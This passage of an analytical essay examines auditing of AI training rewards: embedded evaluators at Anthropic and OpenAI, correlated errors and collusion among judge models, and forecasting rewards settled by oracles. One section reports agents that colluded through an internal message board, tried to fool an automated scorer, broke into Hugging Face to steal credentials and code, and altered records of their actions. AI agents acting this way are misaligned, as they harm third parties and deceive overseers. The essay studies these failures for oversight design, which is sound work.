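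| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information. | OpenAI may request the removal of non-public information. |
| Publication | METR publishes its results and may disclose redactions that affected them. | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |

METR and Transluce are most independent in their funding. METR relies mainly on donations and accepts none from employees of leading AI companies. Companies give it free use of their models, which has value and which they could withdraw, but METR doesn't depend on them for salaries. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar terms for its six-week pilot.

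Goodfire's position is less clearly independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this to contract work and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it values its independence, but assessing a company that might buy it is still awkward.

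Neither company has given up control over appointing its evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The objection about authority seems right, but the assessments may still be useful because METR can publish conclusions that Anthropic dislikes. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company can't veto them.

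The main complaint about OpenAI's scheme is that assessors have too little access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

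Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it also means the public hears about a problem later.

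Giving an auditor more access can leave readers with less evidence. For a review published in October, METR's staff read only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could redact the review or block it entirely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions. METR investigated much more deeply for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the next month, which disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which is plausible because deeper access uncovers more trade secrets. But outsiders then have to rely on METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it, as a smart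 contract has to rely on an attester.

### Company claims and individual rewards

METR's investigation at Anthropic examined claims that the company had made about itself. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August 2026 that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

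A claim that "the risk is low" is much harder to audit than a number, such as a factor of 2 or one of Gujarat's pollution limits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies rarely make standardised claims that somebody could cleanly verify, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. On this view, the embedded assessors have access and a reputation to lose, but often lack a standard to audit against.

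Auditing a reward means checking whether a particular attempt deserved its score. This is separate from auditing a company's general claims, including those about risk, which can be true despite thousands of wrong rewards or misleading despite accurate ones. Some of the audit work at OpenAI connects the two tasks. Apollo will test the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with access to attempts, intermediate versions of the model and records from the monitoring systems. This should reveal more than testing only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

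Assessors can't inspect every reward. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's investigation at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours. Labelling took 47 minutes per attempt in *OSReward*. At that rate, 1,100 hours of checking would cover about 1,400 attempts, which is under 3% of a modest run of 50,000.

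A random sample of 1,400 attempts is large enough to estimate the share of wrong rewards in the whole run. If 2% are wrong, the estimate will usually fall between 1.3% and 2.7%. The laboratory would learn how reliable its verifier had been, but roughly 970 wrong rewards would remain among the unchecked attempts. The sample could also miss rare behaviour. If only five of the 50,000 attempts involve something serious, such as an attack on another company's computers, the sample has an 87% chance of containing none of them. METR therefore plans to search OpenAI's run for misbehaviour as well as sample from it, which improves the chance of finding any kind of failure that its staff know how to look for.

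## Collusion and shared error

A second auditor is useful only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistake and hasn't agreed to hide it. The same is true of judge models on a panel. If five judges all pass an attempt, they may be right, they may share a blind spot, or someone may have arranged the result, and the vote is the same in each case.

People use "collusion" loosely for several different problems, one of which involves no agreement at all. These examples are about restaurant inspections:

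| Problem | Example | Defence that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attesters agree to lie. | Three of five inspectors agree to pass a dirty kitchen. | A majority vote, and any penalty for voting against the majority |
| Attesters err alike without agreeing. | All five inspectors learned from a manual that forgets the cold store. | Adding inspectors, and stakes, because no inspector expects to be wrong |
| An attester colludes with the party judged. | An inspector takes the owner's money and leaves out the mice. | Fines and rewards for the owner that depend on the inspector's report |
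| Judged parties help each other cheat. | Restaurants warn one another when the inspector sets out. | Surprise visits, and comparisons between restaurants |

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to discourage collusion when a customer pays two cloud companies to run the same computation and compares their answers. The companies could save money by agreeing to return the same invented result. Under the design, the first company to report such an agreement escapes punishment and collects a reward, so neither can trust the other to keep quiet. The customer also needs a third party who can rerun the computation to determine who lied.

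Rewarding inspectors for confessing does not correct errors they learned from a faulty manual, because they have nothing to confess. The city would need an inspector with different training, who might also expose a bribed colleague. But even honest, well-trained inspectors will pass a restaurant that heard they were coming and cleaned up for the day.

### Five judges

Suppose five judge models review every attempt, each wrongly passes 10% of the failures, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, a failure gets through only when at least three judges happen to err on it. The chance of that is

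10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

If the judges always err together, the majority passes 10% of the failures, and the laboratory has paid for four judges that add nothing.

Whether judges err independently matters a lot when most attempts fail. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and five judges decide by majority vote, each passing 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. If their errors were independent, they would pass about 99 successes and 8 failures, so about 7% of the passes would be false. If they always voted alike, they would pass 90 successes and 90 failures, so half the passes would be false.

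Real judges fall between these extremes. Suppose that on a share *c* of attempts all five give the same verdict, as if one judge had voted five times, and that on the rest they vote independently. The majority then passes *c* × 10% + (1 − *c*) × 0.9% of the failures. In this simple model, *c* is also the correlation between any two judges' errors. If *c* is 0.39, the majority passes 4.4% of the failures. A panel of 101 judges would still pass 3.9%, because adding judges reduces only the independent errors.

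Three colluding judges on a panel of five can pass any attempt they like, whereas a shared blind spot lets through only the failures it covers. If one of five otherwise independent judges always votes to pass, the majority passes 5% of the failures. With two such judges it passes 27%, and with three it passes all of them, because a majority vote works only if fewer than half of the judges are bad.

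### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

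The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes with a standard formula from survey statistics. For *k* judges with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent votes, which comes to 2.2 for these nine. As the panel grows, the number approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Unanimity was also less reassuring than it sounds, because 9% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

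Some of these errors may be reasonable readings. Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those that people disagreed about most, and a model that sides with 45 people out of 100 has made a different sort of mistake from a judge that approves a flight booking that was never made. But ambiguity probably isn't the whole explanation. When the task was to choose the better of two explanations, the panel matched the human majority 88.7% of the time and was still worth only about two and a half votes.

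Models also make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, so in most cases where the vote was wrong, some model had the correct answer. A laboratory can't simply use the best model instead, because it needs to know the right answers to identify that model.

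More accurate models don't seem to solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on public benchmarks and found that accurate models were more likely to share their errors. According to Kohli, two models that are both wrong give the same answer 60% of the time on some benchmarks, whereas models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of the pattern, since good models would all be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong. In one case, two models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the companies have disclosed no direct link between them. Choosing judges from different companies is therefore a weak guarantee that they will make different errors.

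Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much variety is worth. If two judges wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If two judges each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.36, both judges will accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this rate to 3.3%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and halving both judges' error rates reduces it to 2.0%. Improving accuracy helps more in this example because it reduces both the errors the judges would share by chance and the extra shared errors caused by correlation.

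Their results with 15 open models were similar. Under one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A partner from another family may repeat fewer of the first model's mistakes but make more of its own.

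Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They ask both models about two claims that can't both be true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. When applied to the models' written answers, this check found between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both accepted. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. The check will therefore find fewer errors if a judge has learned to be consistent, even if the judge is wrong just as often.

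None of these tests involved long tasks. But the judges in *OSReward* tended to fail on the same trajectories, so there is little reason to expect long tasks to be an exception.

### An inspector on the owner's side

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole analysed a supervisor who can make a deal with the worker being supervised. An employer hires the supervisor to find out how productive the worker could be. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence, and can hide it but not forge it. If the evidence would cost the worker money, the worker will pay the supervisor to hide it.

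Suppose a report of mice would cost a restaurant owner $10,000, and the city pays its inspector $2,000 for each violation reported. Any bribe between those two sums leaves both the owner and the inspector better off. To prevent bribery, the city can raise the inspector's bonus above $10,000 or reduce the owner's loss below $2,000. Tirole showed that, in his model, the employer can do as well with a contract that makes collusion pointless as with one that tolerates it. But large bonuses are expensive, and the reduced fines are too small to make owners keep their kitchens clean.

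The large bonus works only because the inspector can't forge evidence. An inspector who could plant a mouse in a clean kitchen would earn $10,000 by reporting a violation, or could threaten to do so and collect a bribe from an honest owner.

A judge model can favour an agent even if the two have made no agreement. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that judges also gave higher scores to other models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for differences in accuracy.

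Laboratories often use one of their own models to grade another. Training against such a judge could push an agent's writing towards the judge's style whether or not the work improves. Using a judge from another model family might reduce this kind of favouritism more than it reduces shared mistakes, though Gorbett and colleagues didn't test that.

### Paying attesters to agree

When nobody knows the right answer, an employer can still pay attesters by comparing their reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) calls this *peer prediction*. An attester earns more when its report helps predict another attester's report. With suitable payments, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no attester gains by changing its behaviour while the others stay honest. The designer has to know beforehand how the attesters' observations are likely to be related.

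Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. Suppose two inspectors visit the same kitchens, half of which are clean. An inspector who looks inside reaches the right verdict 90% of the time, and looking costs $1 of effort. The city pays each inspector $10 whenever their verdicts match. If both look, they match 82% of the time and each earns $7.20 on average after the cost. If both write "clean" every time without looking, each earns $10. An inspector who then started looking and reporting what they found would match the other only half the time and earn $4 on average, so neither looks.

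Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. In a simple version, the city pays for matching verdicts on the same kitchen and deducts the same amount when verdicts on two different kitchens match. Inspectors who always write "clean" now gain nothing. But they can still agree on something easier to see, such as whether the sign outside has fresh paint:

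| What both inspectors do | $10 for matching | $10 for matching, minus matches between different kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Look inside and report honestly | $7.20 | $2.20 |
| Always write "clean" | $10 | $0 |
| Pass the half of restaurants with fresh paint | $10 | $5 |

Under both rules, inspectors earn more by reporting what the painted sign says than by doing honest work, because they never disagree about the sign. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) makes this objection and argues that an employer who can check some answers against the truth may do better by ignoring the other attesters and basing pay only on those checks. That seems right wherever a spot check is possible. For example, a laboratory that can phone the airline to check a sample of bookings has little reason to reward judge models for agreeing with each other.

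Judge models used in training can all read an agent's confident closing message, and they agree about it more easily than about a detail in the 80th screenshot. Sun and colleagues trained an inexpensive judge on verdicts that several models agreed on, so it may have learned those models' shared mistakes too.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest public case of AI agents helping one another cheat. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software. In each task of the test, ExploitGym, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone.

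Some agents found that they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal service, and did so. They also reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, obtained some of its internal credentials and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later.

The agents on the board had mostly received tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A task from this set was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the target programs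 can't be exploited in the intended way. If that estimate is right, models must have passed some of those tasks by other means, because only 22% had never yielded a correct answer.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate and could redact their findings, but it didn't pay them, and they say they noted any important redactions.

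#### How many agents took part

The published numbers differ mainly because they count different groups. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, and that about 700 of those joined the attack. Three days later, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that "thousands" of agents had collaborated on the board. It refers to the same 70,000 messages, which Wijk and colleagues attribute to about 1,200 agents, so 1,200 is the figure to use. That figure covers only the main board up to 13 July. Agents also used other boards, and some had done so in training since May, so a count over a longer period could be higher.

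#### What they were looking for

OpenAI's report says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues give a different main motive for the attack. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They put most of their effort into fooling that scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

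The two accounts overlap, since some agents did seek solutions to their own tasks. But the investigators' account explains more, because agents that already had the answers didn't need to steal them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the investigators repeated this point to Fortune. OpenAI had never switched on a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

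#### Why cooperation made the cheating worse

When agents share what they find, a flaw that few would discover alone can spread to all of them. Suppose 1,000 isolated agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a flaw in their scorer. On average, one of them will find it and use it to get a false pass. There is a 63% chance that at least one agent finds the flaw, and if the agents share what they find, all 1,000 can then use it. If all of them do, the average number of false passes rises from 1 to 632.

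Sharing also makes cheating easier to catch with a random audit. An auditor who checks 50 of the 1,000 attempts has a 5% chance of picking the lone cheat, but if everyone is cheating, any of the 50 checks could reveal it.

Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. These were usually agents that expected to fail anyway or had little computing budget left. Penalising an individual agent's score does little to deter such agents, because they have almost nothing to lose. Reward schemes that treat each attempt as a separate competitor don't account for this cooperation. More than 90% of the agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task.

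OpenAI traces part of this willingness to training. It trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, but when the tool wasn't available, agents sometimes improvised their own channels, and training reinforced the behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, became much more common. The July runs were tests rather than training, so the agents were applying habits they had already learned, much like the rewarded shortcuts in OpenAI's two training examples.

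#### Whom they tried to deceive

OpenAI found that the agents tried to deceive the automated graders but showed little sign of trying to mislead human reviewers. Wijk and colleagues found the same in the agents' written reasoning. At least a fifth of the agents they studied showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and the reasons they gave were about the scorer. In one of the worst exceptions, an agent submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository under a harmless description.

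This is only mildly reassuring, because automated graders decide most rewards and a model may have learned to give weight to the judge it encounters most often. Laboratories also learn about their agents largely through automated systems, and a record altered to fool a grader will mislead a person who reads it later.

The two reports differ on how far the tampering got. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in at least 96 of their transcripts, though these outputs were all small and obvious tests. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use logs separate from the transcripts the investigators received.

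The investigators also had a shared-error problem. They couldn't read millions of words in six days, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and its account of the malicious change didn't make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators didn't catch it lying but say they might not have noticed if it had. Using the model was reasonable because the alternative was to read far less, but its summaries are weaker evidence than the messages and transcripts that people checked themselves.

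In this incident, the agents being evaluated colluded with each other. They obtained the flags that were supposed to prove their work, then broke into another company's systems to steal records that might reveal how the scoring worked. The scorer only compared flags, so there was no panel of judges to corrupt. The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether judge models would lie for an agent or for each other.

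#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and removed from its research environment the service that had carried the messages. In its August report, it promised several layers of network restrictions, and monitors that read agents' reasoning during training and tests. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes of an alert. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. However, staff had investigated an alert about the same kind of test in June and let the test continue.

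In October OpenAI ended internet access for its most advanced models during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures limit the damage agents can do outside the company. They are less certain to stop agents from communicating inside the company, since the July agents had no direct internet access either and started with an internal service. Cotra told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone was a "losing battle", because the next models will be better at finding the gaps.

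OpenAI also plans to train models to be more resistant to messages from unverified channels, and to use reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour. This training may reduce agents' willingness to collude, which containment does not address. But agents could learn to evade the reward models, as they could any check added to the reward.

Removing the unsolvable tasks would take away much of the motive, but OpenAI can't be sure which tasks are unsolvable. Some of the 198 may be solvable but too hard for today's models, and those would best show when a new model has become more dangerous.

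## Systems in which an oracle's answer is the reward

When a language model learns to forecast from settled prediction markets, how each market resolved determines the model's reward. If UMA's voters resolved a market incorrectly, training rewards the wrong forecast. Other AI agents are paid by a smart contract once somebody confirms that they finished the job. Language models have also begun to act as oracles, deciding outcomes that people bet on or other models train on.

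### Forecasters trained on Polymarket

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, the model read headlines from before a cutoff date and estimated the probability of a Yes. The reward was the negative Brier score, so confident mistakes received the lowest rewards. A second experiment added about 100,000 software-generated questions.

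In a test on 1,265 later questions, combining seven forecasts from the best model gave an average Brier score of 0.190, where lower is better. OpenAI's o1, probably a far larger model, scored 0.202, and Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151.

In this set-up, UMA's answer becomes a 1 or a 0 in the training data, so an uncorrected error in the news reports, the proposal or the vote reaches the model. Turtel and colleagues describe no check for disputed or mistaken settlements. Their test also used Polymarket's settlements, so a model that had learned to predict the oracle's mistakes would have scored higher.

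### What a wrong resolution teaches

As with Millidge's appeals, the Brier score rewards a forecaster for predicting the official answer, which may be wrong. Suppose an event has probability *q*, and the oracle turns a share *a* of true Yeses into No and a share *b* of true Noes into Yes. The forecast with the highest average reward is then

*q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Rare random errors have little effect on the best forecast. If the oracle gets 2% of answers wrong in each direction, the best forecast for an event with a 95% chance falls only to 93.2%. Errors concentrated in one kind of question have a much larger effect. If 20% of negotiations end in a deal, and voters wrongly accept half of the failed ones as deals, the model learns to forecast 60%. That forecast would suit a trader, since Polymarket pays on the oracle's answer, but a diplomat would want the actual 20% chance of a deal.

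Disputes are too rare to do much damage overall. Wen, Zhou and Huang found 558 disputed events among the 140,582 on Polymarket in October 2025 (*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, 2026). At that rate, 10,000 training questions would include about 40 disputed ones, and the oracle presumably got many of those right. An unknown number of wrong answers also go undisputed.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that models trained on maths problems steadily lost accuracy as the share of wrong answer keys rose, and that no error rate was safe. But the measurable losses it describes were at error rates such as 20–30%, far higher than is likely on Polymarket. Forecasting rewards are noisy even when every resolution is correct, because events given a well-calibrated 80% forecast still don't happen one time in five.

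A laboratory could easily remove the disputed questions, because Polymarket's public data include whether anyone challenged an answer. Avoiding them in advance would be much harder. When Wen and colleagues asked models to predict disputes from the wording of the rules, the best model was right 57% of the time on a test where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### Questions that a model resolves

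Prediction markets produce too few questions for some training runs, so researchers also generate questions from the news. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,120 such questions. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided each outcome from later news, and the team discarded any question that Gemini couldn't settle with high confidence. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179.

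The resolver never sees the forecasts, so the forecaster can't persuade it the way an agent might persuade a judge model with its closing message. The team argues that the resolver's remaining errors are therefore only noise. That seems too strong, because the errors can still follow a pattern that the forecaster learns.

Kota's study of models as oracles contains one such pattern. Three models had to decide whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted an episode of *Saturday Night Live*. He had, but none of the ten articles they received mentioned it, and all three answered No. A forecaster trained with a resolver that treats missing coverage as a No would learn to give low probabilities to events that the press tends to ignore.

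The choice of reward rule affects how heavily one wrong resolution penalizes a good forecast. *Future-as-Label* uses the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded outcome. If an event happens after a 99.9% forecast but the resolver marks it as No, the log score is −6.9, while the negative Brier score cannot fall below −1. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting company Mantic reports that the Brier score was more stable in training, possibly for this reason. Mantic trained an open model on about 10,000 generated questions, and the model's score on a Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

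Generated questions are probably faulty more often than Polymarket's. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 96% of the questions its system generated were verifiable and unambiguous. If Mantic's pipeline were equally good, about 400 of its 10,000 questions would be faulty.

Strict filtering helps remove questions that lack a clear answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 745,000 candidate questions from news articles. The first check rejected 60% of them, usually because the article didn't clearly settle the answer, and further filters left about 52,000. These questions ask for a name or place instead of a Yes or No, so a small judge model checked during training whether each answer matched the recorded one. Its verdicts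 agreed with a second model's about 97% of the time.

The same team found a more serious problem in questions that gave away their own answers. When they didn't remove these hints, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for hints instead of reasoning about events.

### Live questions and market prices

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents forecast the next day's events, because an outcome that hasn't happened yet can't be leaked. Each evening the system collected 500 questions, and the following evening it looked up the answers with a separate program for each type of source. Three small open models generally improved over eight days of training.

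On average, 36% of the questions had no retrievable answer by the deadline, and the team discarded them. Treating these questions as unresolved is sensible, but discarding them can distort the rewards. For example, 30 of 100 similar events might happen. If the sources report 27 of those 30 in time but confirm only 37 of the 70 non-events, 64 questions remain, and the answer to 42% of them is Yes. A forecaster trained on those 64 would learn to predict 42% when the real frequency is 30%.

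Han and colleagues also let agents consult prediction markets, so an agent can earn a good reward by copying the price. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) hid the price for this reason in *Do Your Own Research*. They trained a model to search for its own evidence on 2,113 settled Polymarket questions, and filtered out pages dated after each question's cut-off. They describe no filter for disputed settlements.

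On 265 later questions, chosen because market prices still left the outcome uncertain, their model scored 0.254 (lower is better). The best of the four commercial models they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.256. All five models did worse than a constant guess of 50%, which would have scored 0.250, while the market's prices scored about 0.189. Training did make their model better calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities came closer to how often events happened.

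The market price can also replace the resolution as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes training on 512 Polymarket questions with the current price as the correct answer. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, its outcome will still be 1 or 0, while a good price will be 0.70, which gives a much steadier signal. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes this choice as trading variance for bias. A wrong UMA decision then does not directly affect training, but anyone who pushes the price away from 0.70 changes what the model learns.

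All these forecasters have less influence over their rewards than most agents in training, because the events are already over or the agent can only search for information about them. An agent that could publish articles or write to journalists might find it easier to get a report changed than to improve its forecast. The gamblers who threatened Emanuel Fabian tried to get a report changed in this way.

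### Payment for finished work

A company might lock $200 in a smart contract to pay an agent for translating a manual. Somebody has to read the finished file and report whether the translation is accurate, and the contract then releases the money or returns it. The contract can check that a file arrived but not that the translation is accurate, so errors are most likely to come from the reader's judgement.

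ERC-8004, a draft standard for AI agents on Ethereum from August 2025, provides a common way to record such judgements. Its three public registries hold agents' identities, feedback from their clients, and requests to validators with the validators' answers, given as scores from 0 to 100. A validator might rerun the job, check a cryptographic proof or only read the result. The standard leaves payment, and any penalty for a careless validator, to other systems.

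The identity and feedback registries went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026, while developers were still revising the validation part. At launch, the registries therefore amounted to a directory with customer reviews, which an operator can inflate by posing as several satisfied clients. The proofs of physical work that Xu calls for in *The Agent Economy* remain a proposal.

Payment is a reward in the training sense only if somebody uses it to change the agent. An operator could do this without reinforcement learning, by running several versions and keeping the one that earns most. If one version completes 60% of its jobs and is paid for exactly those, while another completes 50% and is also paid for 20% of jobs that it failed, an operator who looks only at income will keep the second, less capable version.

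Some designs would apply the same incentives to AI oracles. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) describes a proposal from the company Supra in which AI agents lock up a stake, earn fees for accurate answers and lose money for wrong ones. Caldarelli suggests that reinforcement learning would make such agents respond to incentives more predictably than people do. That is plausible, but the network still needs a way to determine which answers were wrong. If it goes by the majority, the agents will learn to predict one another's answers, like entrants in Keynes's beauty contest.

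### Models in place of voters

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce the final decisions in disputed Polymarket events. Of the 558 disputes they found, 259 had reached a final resolution. Five models with web search each answered every question three times, and the team took each model's majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the official result in 232 cases (89.6%), and the weakest model agreed in 71.4%.

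This measures agreement with UMA's answers, which may be wrong. If the official answer was right in 246 of the 259 cases, about 95%, then DeepSeek's real accuracy could be from 85% to 95%, depending on how many of the 13 wrong answers it disagreed with. On a question like the one about Zelensky's jacket, agreement shows only that the model's reading of the rules matched the voters' reading.

The test may have been easier than it sounds, for two reasons. The researchers told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but nothing prevented a search from returning later pages that gave the result. The paper also describes a typical case as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution. Under Polymarket's rules, UMA's vote doesn't decide such a market, because nobody disputed the second proposal. Some of the 259 cases may therefore have been simple ones in which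 somebody proposed an answer too early.

Kota scored the three models against Kalshi's resolutions, mostly of questions that nobody had any special reason to doubt. Each model got 81–82% right. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.9% of the time because the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69.

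Kota also had the models read one another's reasoning and answer again. The final answers were right only 76% of the time, and Kota concludes that confident models had led others to abandon correct answers. The paper's counts don't support this explanation. Only 88 of 3,567 answers changed after the discussion, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The counts for each model imply that all three were already five to seven percentage points less accurate than when tested alone, before they had seen one another's answers, so something else in the set-up must have caused most of the drop.

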